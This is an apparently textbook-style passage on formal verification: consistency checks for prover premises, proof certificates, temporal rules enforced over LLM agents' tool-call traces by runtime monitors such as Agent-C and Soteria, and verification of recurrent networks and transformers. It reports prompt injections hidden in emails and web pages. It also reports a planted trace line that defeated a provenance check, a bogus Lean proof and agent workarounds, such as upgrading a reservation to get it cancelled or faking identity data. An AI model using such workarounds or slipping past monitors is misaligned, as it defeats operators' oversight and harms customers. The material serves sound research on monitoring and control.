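**Are the premises consistent?** Contradictory premises imply every conjecture. If the file contains a contradiction, such as the earlier clash with "refund every customer who asks", the prover returns `Theorem` for refund → verified, and would do the same for "no customer is verified". To check for this, the operator can delete the conjecture and use a model finder to search for a model of the premises. The proof may also show that the premises are inconsistent, if it reaches a contradiction without using the negated conjecture.

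**Can the rule ever be triggered?** Consistent premises may still rule out every refund. Suppose one rule forbids refunds during a fraud review, and another formula, meant to describe a single account, makes a review open at every world. No refund then occurs in any model, so refund → verified is true for a useless reason. The operator can add this line, where `?` means ∃, and ask for a model again:

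```
fof(trigger, axiom, ? [X] : refund(X) ).
```

A similar line should require that at least one world has an unverified customer. It catches the earlier mistake of writing "this customer is verified" as a fact about every world.

An operator can test whether a proof needs a premise by removing the premise and running the prover again. In the refund file, removing reflexivity allows a countermodel in which the agent is mistaken. Removing the refund rule allows a countermodel with a single world, where the agent knowingly pays an unverified customer. The proof therefore needs both premises. If the goal still followed without the refund rule, the other premises would be enough to prove it, and the operator should find out which ones the proof uses.

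A proof that still works under weaker assumptions is sometimes good news. The earlier escalation result, ¬K_a verified → K_a escalate, needs the Euclidean condition but not reflexivity, so it holds even for an agent with a faulty database, as long as the agent notices what it doesn't know.

A proof can depend on reflexivity at a world that is only possible, so checking reflexivity at the actual world isn't enough. In an example from Steen and Sutcliffe, the premises imply that Alex could get rich, and that if anyone is rich at a world, nobody else is rich at any world accessible from it. The goal is that somebody could get rich without their advisor getting rich. This follows with axiom T but not in K or D, where the world in which Alex gets rich might not be accessible from itself. The proof also fails if different people may exist at different worlds, since Alex might then not exist at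 the actual world.

The printed proof can make some of these runs unnecessary. The 2026 competition rules require each inference to list exactly the earlier formulas it uses, so a premise that appears nowhere in such a proof isn't needed. A premise that does appear might not be needed either, because another proof might avoid it.

Adding rules to the policy leaves the old proof valid, because extra premises can't stop a conclusion from following. But a new rule can contradict the old ones or prevent refunds altogether, so the operator should repeat the first two checks after each addition.

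### Proof certificates and what they leave to trust

Provers are large, heavily optimised programs, and some of them have errors. In the 2025 evaluation, MleanCoP and nanoCoP-M gave opposite answers on 11 problems. Steen and colleagues traced the conflict to apparent unsoundness in nanoCoP-M and discarded its answers on those problems. An operator shouldn't have to trust a prover's answer without checking it. A proof certificate records the proof in enough detail for a separate program to check.

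ProoVer's *Proof Structure* describes a standard form for such records. The proof starts from the axioms and the negated conjecture and ends with `$false`. Each step has a status that determines what the checker tests. In the proof for the refund file, the negated conjecture has the status `cth`. The step that introduces the name c has the status `esa`, because it preserves satisfiability but doesn't follow logically from the line before. The remaining steps have the status `thm`, meaning each follows from the lines it cites.

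A verifier called GDV checks that the starting formulas come from the problem file, that no step depends on itself, and that the proof ends in a contradiction. It then passes the individual inferences to a prover that the user trusts. The user still has to trust a prover, but checking a single inference is much easier than solving the original problem. A companion tool called AGMV does a similar job for countermodels. A person can check the two-world countermodel above by hand.

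Verifiers can also make mistakes, and the first competition to test them took place in July 2026. According to the *ProoVer-2026* announcement, each verifier receives 50 valid proofs and 50 with planted errors, and has 30 seconds to classify each proof as verified, failed or uncertain.

Another approach is to keep the trusted part of the checker very small. In Libal and Volpe's checker for modal proofs, a small kernel implements the rules of classical logic. Anyone can add a description of a new proof format, but the description can only restrict which rules the kernel tries, so an error in it may make the checker reject a valid proof but can't make it accept an invalid one. The proof assistant Lean also relies on a small kernel to check proofs from untrusted sources (Freer and Subramanian, *Lean*, 2026).

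Even then, the user has to check what the proof assumes. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a bogus proof that exploited a flaw in Lean. Lean's list of the axioms the proof used included one that requires trusting the compiler as well as the kernel. The post recommends inspecting that list and calls for more independent kernels, so that a flaw in one program isn't enough to get a false proof accepted.

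A certificate covers only the formulas in the file. If the operator wrote the policy in modal form, Leo-III's proof applies to the translated version, and Steen and colleagues leave converting such proofs back into modal logic to future work. The operator therefore still has to trust the translator or test it on formulas with known answers. Checking a proof also cannot establish whether *verified* was meant to describe the account or the person. AI systems now produce many machine-checked proofs, which shifts the difficulty from finding a proof to stating the right formula. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that AI produced about 16 million lines of Lean code for a single mathematical reference work.

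## Specifying a language-model agent over its tool calls

A language-model agent comes with no list of states in which to evaluate formulas, so we evaluate them over a trace of its tool calls. Each time the model calls a tool, the surrounding software can record the tool's name, the inputs and the result. This record is a first-order structure whose objects are calls instead of possible worlds, and the relation c′ ≺ c, "c′ came before c", replaces the accessibility relation. Functions give each call's details, such as c.tool for the tool that call c used and c.result for the result it returned.

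Checking an agent's final answer can't replace checking its trace. *AgentLTL* (2026) gives an example in which two runs of an agent that answers questions about code end with the same correct answer, although the agent searched and read the files in one run and retrieved nothing in the other. The refund rule also has to be checked against the trace, because a payment to a verified customer looks the same whether or not the agent checked that the customer was verified.

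### From a temporal formula to a rule about calls

Suppose an airline's policy says that before cancelling a reservation, the agent must check that the customer hasn't already flown any part of it. Using the temporal operators G and P from earlier, a first attempt is G(cancel → P check). But this allows one check to cover every later cancellation, whoever's reservation it is. We need a variable r for the reservation:

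∀r G(cancel(r) → P unflown(r))

Here unflown(r) is true at the moment when a check on r returns "true", meaning that no flights have been flown. A trace is a line of calls, so G becomes "for every call" and P becomes "for this call or some earlier one":

∀r ∀c (Cancel(c, r) → ∃c′ ((c′ ≺ c ∨ c′ = c) ∧ Unflown(c′, r)))

No call is both a cancellation and a check, so we can drop c′ = c. Each cancellation also has exactly one reservation number, which we write as c.rid, so we can compare numbers directly instead of quantifying over r:

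∀c (c.tool = cancel → ∃c′ (c′ ≺ c ∧ c′.tool = check ∧ c′.rid = c.rid ∧ c′.result = true))

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) gives this rule as its first example. But in the paper's tests, the check takes a list of flights, not a reservation number, so the rule also has to mention the lookup that connects the two.

The following trace has five calls:

| Call | Tool | Reservation | Result |
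|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | look up | A17 | details |
| 2 | check | A17 | true |
| 3 | cancel | A17 | cancelled |
| 4 | check | B52 | true |
| 5 | cancel | B52 | cancelled |

The cancellations are calls 3 and 5. The rule is true because we can choose call 2 as c′ for call 3, and call 4 for call 5. If the reservation number in call 4 were changed to A17, call 3 would still comply, but the only checks before call 5 would both be on A17, so the rule would be false. The first attempt, G(cancel → P check), is true of both the original trace and the changed one.

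Quantifying over reservation numbers lets one rule cover numbers that nobody has listed. If the operator knew every number in advance, a separate rule for each would work without quantifiers. Checking the quantified rule takes little computation, since for each cancellation a program only has to search the earlier calls. The extra moments that caused trouble for provers don't arise, because the program evaluates the formula in a given finite trace rather than reasoning from axioms about time.

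The refund rule can take the same form:

∀c (c.tool = refund → ∃c′ (c′ ≺ c ∧ c′.tool = verify ∧ c′.customer = c.customer ∧ c′.result = true))

This replaces K_a verified with a successful identity check somewhere in the trace. It has the same fault as K_a P verified, because a check made a year ago still counts. Metric temporal logic can add a time limit, such as "within the last 24 hours", if the trace records times.

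### What the trace has to record

Many traces don't record times or much of the other information needed to check a policy. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) ran five general rules over recorded runs from existing security benchmarks. A typical rule requires approval before every destructive action. The rules flagged 70.1 per cent of the successful attacks on GPT-4o in AgentDojo, a benchmark of malicious instructions hidden in emails and web pages. But they flagged 29.3 per cent of ordinary runs overall, and 79.2 per cent of those in banking.

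AgentDojo's traces contain no approvals, so on these traces "no transfer without approval" amounts to "no transfers". A list of forbidden keywords would have given the same verdicts, but this wasn't the fault of the logic.

More specific rules, such as those about where a payee's details came from, distinguished attacks from ordinary runs better. But these rules depend on parts of the trace that an attacker can write into. One planted line defeated a simple check of this kind on 94 to 99 per cent of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. Kekatos and colleagues prevented this by tying each value to the lookup that produced it. The refund agent needs the same protection, so "verified" has to come from the identity database and not from an email containing the word.

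### Agent-C: testing each call before it runs

Rules about traces can also stop a violation before it happens. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, describe Agent-C, which tests each tool call that a model proposes. The operator writes the policy with five predicates:

- **Forall:** every call to a tool satisfies a condition.
- **Exists:** some call to a tool satisfies a condition.
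- **Before:** every call to one tool comes after a suitable call to another.
- **After:** a suitable call to another tool follows every call to the first.
- **Seq:** a call to one tool occurs, and a call to another occurs later.

The conditions can compare inputs and earlier results. They can also use facts that Agent-C reads from the tools' databases, such as whether a payment method is the one the customer used for the original order. This helps when a fact isn't in the trace because the agent never looked it up.

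Each predicate has a fixed first-order translation. The cancellation rule is a Before formula, whose translation we derived above. The translation of After is the same, except that c′ must come later than c. Each predicate relates at most two calls, which limits what the language can express. Suppose every C call needs an earlier B call that itself has an earlier A call. Combining "B before every C" with "A before every B" is too strict, because it also requires an A before any B that has no C after it.

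Let τ be the trace so far with the proposed call added, and let Ψ be the policy. Agent-C translates both and uses the SMT solver Z3 to check whether they are satisfiable together, leaving the rest of the trace open. This tests whether *some* continuation of the trace complies. Requiring every continuation to comply would block almost every call, since nearly any run could later break a rule.

If the agent proposes call 5 in the altered trace, where nobody checked B52, the formulas are unsatisfiable because no later call can add an earlier check. Agent-C therefore rejects the cancellation. If a policy instead requires a receipt after every refund, Agent-C allows a proposed refund because the receipt can still come. When the model tries to finish, Agent-C adds an End event, after which no tool call can occur. If the receipt is missing at that point, the formulas are unsatisfiable.

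The continuation Z3 finds may include a lookup result the database would never return or a call the model would never make. Passing the test therefore shows only that the formulas don't yet rule out compliance.

After a rejection, Agent-C has the model generate another call. If it has access to the model's token probabilities, it can go back to the start of the rejected call and continue from there; otherwise, it prompts the model again. It also discards a call if Z3 finds no answer within two minutes, so a timeout may make the agent fail a task but can't lead to a violation. Kamath and colleagues prove that every run that ends normally complies with Ψ. The theorem doesn't cover runs that end with an error caused by an outstanding obligation.

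Agent-C was tested on τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service with 115 retail and 50 airline tasks, and on 34 additional adversarial tasks in which the customer wants something the policy forbids. Across all the tasks, Agent-C raised conformance, the share of runs without a violation, from 77.4 to 100 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7 to 100 per cent for GPT-5. Without Agent-C, both models conformed in about 86 per cent of runs on the ordinary tasks, but Sonnet's total was lower because it conformed in only 12 of the 34 adversarial tasks.

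The table gives percentages for the ordinary tasks. Success means completing the task without a violation.

| Model | Tasks | Conformance without Agent-C | Success without Agent-C | Success with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | retail | 93.0 | 76.5 | 80.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | airline | 70.0 | 42.0 | 43.5 |
| GPT-5 | retail | 91.9 | 71.0 | 73.6 |
| GPT-5 | airline | 71.3 | 38.0 | 42.8 |

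Average success, weighted by the number of tasks, rose from 66.1 to 69.3 per cent for Sonnet and from 61.0 to 64.3 per cent for GPT-5. The paper's abstract gives higher figures, 71.8 to 75.2 and 66.1 to 70.6, which these results don't reproduce, but the gains are similar in size. Small models gained much more. Qwen3-8B, which broke a rule in three quarters of its runs without Agent-C, improved from 11.3 to 42.1 per cent on the retail tasks. Some of the gain follows from the definition of success, since a completed task with a violation counts as a failure.

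### Soteria: proving a plan before acting

Agent-C tests one call at a time and has no information about what the agent intends to do next. Soteria, a system by He and colleagues, has the model write a plan first and tries to prove that the plan complies. The plan is a small transition structure, though it describes only what the agent intends to do in one task.

The proof depends on what the tools do, so each tool has a contract with a precondition on the inputs and a postcondition on the result. A payment tool's contract might require a positive amount and a valid payment method, and guarantee that the tool returns a confirmation number. Language models draft the contracts and the policy formulas, and people correct them.

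A plan is a guarded transition system, which is a graph whose arrows are tool calls. Each arrow can have a guard, a condition that must be true before the agent takes it. He and colleagues give this faulty plan for a cancellation:

1. Look up the reservation.
2. Work out the hours since the booking, *hrs*.
3. If hrs ≤ 24, cancel the reservation. Otherwise, refuse.

For each state s of the plan, Soteria computes a formula Σ(s) that describes what must be true of the plan's variables there. It builds Σ(s) by following the arrows from the start and adding each guard and each tool's postcondition. It then gives three kinds of proof obligation to Dafny, an automated program verifier:

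- **Contracts:** if the plan calls a tool at s under guard g, then Σ(s) ∧ g must imply the tool's precondition.
- **Progress:** Σ(s) must be satisfiable and must imply that at least one guard is true, so that the plan can't get stuck. In the example, hrs ≤ 24 or hrs > 24 is always true.
- **Policy:** every path to an end state must satisfy every policy formula.

To express the policy formulas, Soteria adds variables that exist only for the proof. They include a step counter and, for each relevant tool, a list of the calls made so far. "For every call" then becomes "for every position in the list", and ≺ becomes a comparison of step numbers. The cancellation rule becomes

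∀i < |cancels| ∃j < |checks| (checks[j].step < cancels[i].step ∧ checks[j].rid = cancels[i].rid ∧ checks[j].result = true)

On the path where the faulty plan cancels, *cancels* has one entry and *checks* has none, so no j exists and the proof fails. Soteria sends the model a description of the failure, and the model can retry up to eight times. The plan needs a check before the cancellation and, because the check might return false, a guard that allows the cancellation only if the result is true.

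Another proof variable records which tools' results contributed to each value. This allows rules such as "the refund amount must come from a reservation lookup", which can't be checked from a list of inputs and results alone because two equal amounts may have different origins.

The proof covers every path through the plan, but it assumes that the tools satisfy their contracts, and Soteria accepts only plans without loops. The agent may also depart from the plan, so Soteria adds a runtime monitor. Before each call, the monitor evaluates the policy formulas on the trace without a solver, as we did by hand for the five calls. If it blocks a call, the agent receives the reason and the remaining steps of the plan.

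Soteria also has a strict mode that allows only the calls in the plan. The static proof alone then provides the whole guarantee, but the agent can't look up another reservation if the customer asks it to halfway through.

He and colleagues tested four models on 207 tasks. Of these, 50 airline and 114 retail tasks came from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, and 43 came from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long computer tasks such as editing files. The policies for airline, retail and Toolathlon tasks took 24, 33 and 41 formulas respectively. Conformance was 100 per cent throughout. The table compares Soteria's success rate, in per cent, with the best result from an unguarded agent or any of three other guardrail systems.

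| Model | Airline: best other / Soteria | Retail: best other / Soteria | Toolathlon: best other / Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50.0 / 60.0 | 20.2 / 35.1 | 2.3 / 11.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.0 / 62.0 | 38.6 / 45.6 | 2.3 / 16.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0 / 70.0 | 31.6 / 56.1 | 4.7 / 9.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.0 / 88.0 | 46.5 / 90.4 | 11.6 / 18.6 |

Each figure comes from one attempt per task, so the smaller differences may not be reliable. When He et al. ran the airline tasks five times with GPT-5.4-mini and only three planning retries, Soteria averaged 50.8 per cent and AgentSpec, a rule-based monitor, 48.0 per cent. The confidence intervals overlapped.

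Soteria's parts were added one at a time on the airline tasks to separate the effects of proof from those of monitoring. Sub-plans are verified procedures, such as a standard cancellation, that the model can reuse.

| Version | GPT-5.4-mini: success, violations | Gemini 3 Flash: success, violations |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified plan | 44%, 13 | 32%, 27 |
| With static proof | 46%, 10 | 32%, 24 |
| With sub-plans as well | 50%, 12 | 38%, 22 |
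| With the runtime monitor as well | 60%, 0 | 62%, 0 |

Static proof removed only three violations for each model. Unprovable plans can't be the main reason it removed so few, at least for GPT-5.4-mini, because 65 of that model's 68 plans passed verification in a separate test with sub-plans. More likely, the agents didn't follow their plans. The monitor removed the remaining violations and accounts for most of the gain in success. Gemini completed 62 per cent of tasks, with or without violations, both before and after He and colleagues added the monitor, but with the monitor none of the completed tasks involved violations.

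### What 100 per cent conformance measures

Agent-C and Soteria reach 100 per cent almost by construction, because each blocks any call that would break one of its formulas and the evaluation then counts violations of the same rules. A lower score would reveal a bug in the monitor, but the evaluation can't detect rules that somebody left out or encoded wrongly. While auditing their results, He and colleagues corrected some wrong formulas and added missing ones. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of such 100 per cent results as "Very Low", partly because the results come from few studies in narrow domains.

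Soteria's published airline rules still appear to have gaps. In one unguarded run, the agent upgraded a reservation to business class to make it eligible for cancellation, then cancelled it. He and colleagues say the policy doesn't permit this workaround. But their printed formulas allow a cabin change, and they allow cancelling any reservation that an earlier lookup showed to be in business class. An agent would therefore satisfy all 24 formulas if it upgraded the reservation, looked it up again, checked the flights and then cancelled.

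The compensation rules have a simpler fault. The policy sets $100 per passenger for a cancelled flight and $50 for a delayed one. One printed formula requires the amount to be either $100 or $50 per passenger, and another requires the flight to have been cancelled or delayed, but nothing ties the $100 to cancellations or the $50 to delays. An agent could pay $100 per passenger for a delay and still score 100 per cent. Testing the formulas on example situations, as suggested earlier for the refund rule, would catch this.

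Other requirements are never written as formulas. The coverage check by He and colleagues included only rules that concern state-changing actions and that a monitor can enforce from the tool calls. An agent that promises a customer a refund in conversation, without calling the refund tool, breaks none of these rules.

Conformance is more informative when no exact monitor controls the agent. Without a guardrail, Claude Opus 4.6 broke at least one rule in 18 per cent of the airline tasks, even though its instructions included the full policy.

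The success rates depend on the benchmark's checker, which also has gaps. *Veritas* (2026) tested the τ²-bench checker on runs that were almost right. The checker rejected all of these runs on 89 tasks but accepted at least one on 33 others. On some further tasks, it couldn't distinguish a correct run from one in which the agent did nothing.

### Why blocking can secure "never" but not "eventually"

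"Never refund an unverified customer" is a safety property. If a trace violates it, some call completes the violation, and nothing later can repair it. A monitor that intercepts every call before it runs, and can evaluate the rule at that point, can prevent the violation by blocking that call.

"Every approved refund is eventually paid" is a liveness property. However long a payment has been outstanding, the agent could still make it, so no single call violates the property and there is nothing to block. The agent violates it by never making the payment call, which a monitor that only blocks calls can't supply.

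Real runs end, so the monitor can check for outstanding obligations when the agent tries to finish. Agent-C does this with its End event, and ends the run with an error if an obligation is outstanding. *MENTOR* has rules about what must happen before the agent calls "done", and Soteria checks obligations at the end of the task. But the agent may still never make the missing call, or the payment service may be down. Soteria's static proof helps by requiring the follow-up call on every path to a successful end. One Toolathlon rule, for example, requires an agent to read a file back after writing it. The proof shows that an agent following the plan to a successful end will read the file back, but not that the agent will reach that end.

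An operator can turn some liveness properties into safety properties by adding a limit. For example, the monitor can enforce "at most five other calls between approval and payment" by blocking a sixth. The rule still holds if the agent gets stuck after the fifth call and never pays.

Obligations can also conflict with prohibitions. Suppose the agent must pay every refund it approves, but may pay only after a successful identity check. If the agent approves a refund and the check then fails, the agent can't comply with both rules. Agent-C would allow the approval, because Z3 can find a possible continuation in which the check succeeds. The operator can prevent this conflict by requiring the check to succeed before the agent approves the refund.

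### What blocking costs

A monitor that blocked every tool call would enforce every prohibition, but the agent couldn't complete any tasks. Some of the systems that He and colleagues compared with Soteria came close to this. On Toolathlon with GPT-5.4-mini, AgentSpec raised conformance from 41.9 to 93.0 per cent, but the share of tasks completed, with or without violations, fell from 11.6 to 2.3 per cent. On the retail tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 53.5 per cent without a guardrail and between 35.1 and 44.7 per cent with the three systems compared with Soteria.

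With Soteria, Opus completed 90.4 per cent. Much of that gain probably comes from the plan rather than the checks. Without a plan, Opus often gathered all the information it needed and then transferred the customer to a human without making the change. However, Soteria more than doubled the cost of an airline task with Opus, from $0.32 to $0.80. On Toolathlon it cut the cost by more than half, but Opus completed only 18.6 per cent of the tasks, compared with 30.2 per cent without a guardrail, counting runs with violations.

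Blocking an agent's unsafe actions can make it fail its task, an effect that Dantas and colleagues' survey calls the verifier tax. In the best-known study of this effect, a verifier intercepted up to 94 per cent of unsafe actions, but in most settings agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly. The survey concludes that blocked agents look for other unsafe routes, and that enforcement reduces the number of tasks they complete safely and correctly.

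The original results don't support the second conclusion. The agents did poorly at the tasks whether or not a verifier blocked their calls. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested two small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on τ-bench. The safe success rate was between 0 and 2.6 per cent with no verifier and between 0 and 4.7 per cent with a verifier that knew the policy. It didn't fall in any of the four combinations of model and domain. Counting unsafe successes too, runs without tool errors succeeded 18.7 per cent of the time when the verifier blocked a call and 21.3 per cent when it didn't. For runs with tool errors, the figures were 7.7 and 13.1 per cent.

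The verifier was also the same small language model with a different prompt, so the study doesn't measure the effect of a formal monitor. It does show that checking can increase token use substantially, since the versions with a verifier and an added planning step used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens.

Sah and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-20B broke the rules by using made-up data in 93.7 per cent of its retail runs. In one, a customer declined to give identifying details, so the agent called the identity lookup with the name John Doe and the postcode 12345. The lookup succeeded and gave the agent access to an account. A trace like this satisfies our refund rule for tool calls, because it contains an earlier identity check with a positive result. To exclude it, the rule must also require the check's inputs to come from the customer's messages, and the trace must record those messages.

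## Checking a neural network whose equations are known

We can calculate a network's action from its weights and inputs, so the weights determine which state can follow which. Instead of listing the arrows between states, we write a formula T(s, s′) that is true when an arrow leads from state s to state s′. There are infinitely many states because they are vectors of real numbers, but the formula is finite and an arithmetic solver can work on it directly.

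Requirements then become arithmetic too. Suppose a small network takes two inputs, the identity-check score and the size of the claim, and the company pays if the output is positive. A simple version of the refund rule is output > 0 → score ≥ 0.9. This rule refers only to the network's inputs and outputs, and does not contain K_a.

### One unit in linear inequalities

Many networks alternate between weighted sums, which are already linear, and a unit called ReLU, where ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. To encode y = ReLU(z), we need bounds L < 0 < U such that z always lies between L and U, and a variable δ that is either 0 or 1:

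- y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z
- y ≤ Uδ
- y ≤ z − L(1 − δ)

If δ is 1, the last line becomes y ≤ z, so y = z, and z can't be negative. If δ is 0, the second line makes y equal 0, and z can't be positive. Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) handles linear constraints where some variables must be whole numbers, and a MILP solver can decide whether such constraints have a solution.

For example, let the state x lie between 0 and 3, let the action be a = ReLU(x − 1), and let the next state be x′ = x − a. Since x − 1 lies between −1 and 2, the constraints are

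a ≥ 0, a ≥ x − 1, a ≤ 2δ, a ≤ x − δ

To prove that x′ is at most 1, we add the negation, x − a > 1. This means a < x − 1, which contradicts the second constraint. So x′ ≤ 1 for all of the infinitely many starting states.

That proof didn't use δ, but a proof that x′ ≥ 1 whenever x ≥ 1 does. The negation is now x ≥ 1 and a > x − 1. If δ is 1, the last constraint gives a ≤ x − 1. If δ is 0, the third gives a ≤ 0, and since x ≥ 1, again a ≤ x − 1. Both cases contradict a > x − 1. If we let δ take any value between 0 and 1, however, there is a false counterexample with x = 1, δ = 1/3 and a = 2/3. MILP solvers usually try this relaxed problem first because it is quick to solve, and split into cases only if it doesn't show whether the property holds. With n undecided units there can be 2ⁿ cases.

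Interval bound propagation, which takes less computation, tracks only a lower and an upper bound for each quantity. Here x is in [0, 3] and a is in [0, 2], so x − a is in [−2, 3]. These bounds are correct but too loose to prove x′ ≤ 1, because the method does not account for a growing with x.

### Agents with memory

*LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) applies this encoding to agents that have memory and act repeatedly. Each agent observes part of the environment, and a recurrent network turns the observation and the agent's memory into an action and a new memory. The environment's current state and all the agents' actions determine a set of possible next states, so the model can include disturbances such as wind. A state of the whole system includes every agent's memory. Requirements are LTL formulas whose atoms are linear inequalities about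 the environment, and the system satisfies a requirement only if every run from every initial state satisfies it.

If a requirement looks at most t steps ahead, checking it is decidable for networks and environments that linear constraints can describe. We make t + 1 copies of the state variables and t copies of the constraints for one step, add the negated requirement, and pass everything to an MILP solver. The size of the problem grows linearly with t. We have to negate the whole requirement rather than check its parts separately, because "p or q" can hold in every run even if some runs violate p and others violate q.

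Whether an agent meets a requirement with no time limit is undecidable in general. A recurrent network with exact arithmetic can simulate any Turing machine, and if the environment copies the agent's action into its state, "does this number ever exceed c?" can encode whether the machine halts. On a real computer, numbers have a fixed length, so the number of states is finite and the question is decidable in principle, but there are far too many states to check them all.

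Some unlimited requirements can still be settled. To refute "eventually φ", Hosseini and colleagues search for a lasso, a run that returns to an earlier state, including the same memory, without φ having been true at any point. The run could repeat that loop forever without φ ever becoming true. In our example, the state x = 1 leads to a = 0 and back to x = 1, so "eventually x ≤ 1/2" is false. Some failures have no lasso. For example, if a positive number halves at each step, "eventually the number is 0" is false, but no state repeats.

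The algorithm as printed can wrongly declare a property false, because it checks whether the sets of states reachable at two different steps overlap, and two different runs can cause the overlap. Take a counter that starts anywhere between 0 and 1 and goes up by 1 at each step. Every run eventually reaches at least 10. But a run that starts at 1 and a run that starts at 0 both pass through the value 1, one step apart, so the algorithm would declare "eventually at least 10" false. The check must require a single run to visit the same state twice, which the MILP encoding can express because it has separate variables for each step.

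To prove "always φ", the method looks for an inductive invariant, a set of states that contains every initial state, that no step leaves, and whose members all satisfy φ. In our example, one step takes [0, 3] into [0, 1], so [0, 3] is an invariant and proves "always x ≤ 3". The program can collect the reachable states step by step until a step adds nothing new. It can also start from all states, reachable or not, and apply the transition repeatedly until every remaining state satisfies φ, checking the first few steps from the actual initial states separately. Either search may run out of time.

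### Sizes and running times

Hosseini and colleagues tested small control tasks with a limit of 10,000 seconds per question. The time ranges in the table cover different tolerances for the same requirement.

| Task | Requirement | Recurrent units | Most steps searched | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | the pole always stays balanced | 16 | 9 | 2–3 s, refuted |
| Cart Pole | the same | two layers of 16 | 9 | 5–12 s, proved |
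| Pendulum | the pendulum eventually points up | 10 | 20 | 32–183 s |
| Pendulum | the same | 20 | 20 | 2,156–6,903 s |
| Pendulum | the same | two layers of 10 | 20 | 8,626 s, and three timeouts |
| Lunar Lander | the tilt is within a limit after t steps | two layers of 32 | 10 | 396–553 s at t = 10 |

In a fourth task, two or four agents had to cover landmarks, each using a network with two layers of eight units. Running time grew almost exponentially as the number of steps increased to nine.

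According to the abstract, the new method is faster by an order of magnitude, but on Lunar Lander it was 3.5 to 4 times as fast as Hosseini and Lomuscio's 2023 method at ten steps and 1.3 to 1.7 times as fast at four to eight. The gain is much larger at one or two steps, where bound propagation alone gives the answer almost instantly. At longer horizons, bound propagation still helps by showing that some units are always on or always off, which fixes their δ before the MILP solver starts. The 2019 method of Akintunde and colleagues took over two hours for five steps and timed out at six.

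Hosseini and colleagues replaced the sines and cosines in these tasks with piecewise-linear approximations, so a proof carries over to the original task only if it allows for the approximation error. If the program follows the printed lasso algorithm, its refutations for the pendulum are unreliable, because the pendulum's starting position is uncertain. The printed requirement for Cart Pole, θ ≤ ε, limits the pole's angle in only one direction, so a pole that fell the other way would satisfy it. This is probably a misprint, since the Lunar Lander requirement uses |θ|, but a solver would accept either formula.

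### Work since then

The 2026 successors check longer time spans and handle more complicated physics, mostly for controllers without memory. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) describes CLIPPER, which checks that a system reaches a goal and avoids unsafe states within a fixed number of steps. It combines fast bound propagation with case splits, and can split on the state at an intermediate step as well as on the network's units. CLIPPER proved six of eight standard benchmarks whose requirements hold. One of the six, a simple vehicle over 50 steps, took it 79 seconds. The same benchmark took two earlier MILP-based tools 3,941 and 16,348 seconds, but took CORA, a tool that propagates sets of states, only 13. Neither CLIPPER nor any competitor solved the quadrotor (12 state variables, 50 steps) or the docking spacecraft (4 variables, 40 steps).

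*The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) presents FaBRIC, which also works backwards, computing which states might lead to an unsafe one. If no initial state is among them, the system is safe up to the time limit.

Methods like these can't be extended to unlimited time because their approximation errors compound from step to step, as *Vancomycert* (2026) explains. Proofs for all future time still rely on invariants. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition benchmark that requires such proofs over an entire state space. Its networks have 1,000 to 4,000 parameters, and its systems have two to six state variables.

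### What changes with a language model

A language model's weights also define its computation exactly, and its developer has them. But according to *Vertex-Softmax* (2026), existing guarantees for models of this size apply to wrappers around the model, distributions of prompts, tests or traces. None covers the worst case of the model's own computation.

One reason is size. One competition benchmark consists of questions about two vision transformers, image classifiers that share the basic design of language models. They have only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, because the benchmark's designers reduced the number of layers and attention heads to make them easier to check. Difficulty also depends on how much of the input can vary. The competition includes an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but some of the questions about it let only a single pixel vary.

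Attention, the operation by which a transformer combines information from different tokens, also doesn't fit the linear encoding. It multiplies a "query" computed from one token by "keys" computed from others, and both vary with the input. Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, proved that finding the worst case for a single attention head is NP-hard even with only two tokens, and that this multiplication is the cause. If the query is fixed, the worst case can be computed in polynomial time. NP-hardness alone doesn't rule out practical tools, because checking ReLU networks is also NP-hard. One competition benchmark encodes instances of a standard NP-complete logic problem as ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Ataei's method gave tighter bounds than linear bound propagation on every head of GPT-2 small, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. Each bound covers only one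 head, though, and checking the whole model would require carrying the bounds through all twelve layers.

The softmax, which turns attention scores into weights, uses the exponential function. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023) shows that checking networks with sigmoid or tanh units is decidable if and only if the first-order theory of the real numbers with exponentiation is. A softmax over two scores is a sigmoid of their difference, so the same question arises for transformers. *On the elementary theory of the real exponential field* (Berarducci and Gallinaro, 2026) gives a new proof that the theory is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture, which is still open, is true. Bounds on the exponential are enough for many practical proofs, so decidability matters less than how much computation it takes to find good bounds.

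*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies whether some input makes a transformer encoder accept. This problem is undecidable for idealised encoders and decidable with fixed-width arithmetic, though still NEXPTIME-hard in some settings. Many verifiers model the network with exact real numbers, but the deployed network rounds, so the proof is about a different calculation from the one that runs. Ladner and colleagues note that a counterexample very close to the boundary can appear or disappear depending on how the software performs the calculation.

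A language model's output is usually random as well. Softmax gives every token a positive probability, so a model that samples from the full distribution could produce any text, including a forbidden refund call. Every "never" rule about its output is then false. The operator can instead check a version that always picks the most likely token, check one that excludes unlikely tokens, or try to prove a bound on the probability of a violation, each of which is a different requirement. The model also takes the conversation so far as input at every step, so its state grows with each token, unlike the fixed-size memory of the recurrent agents above.

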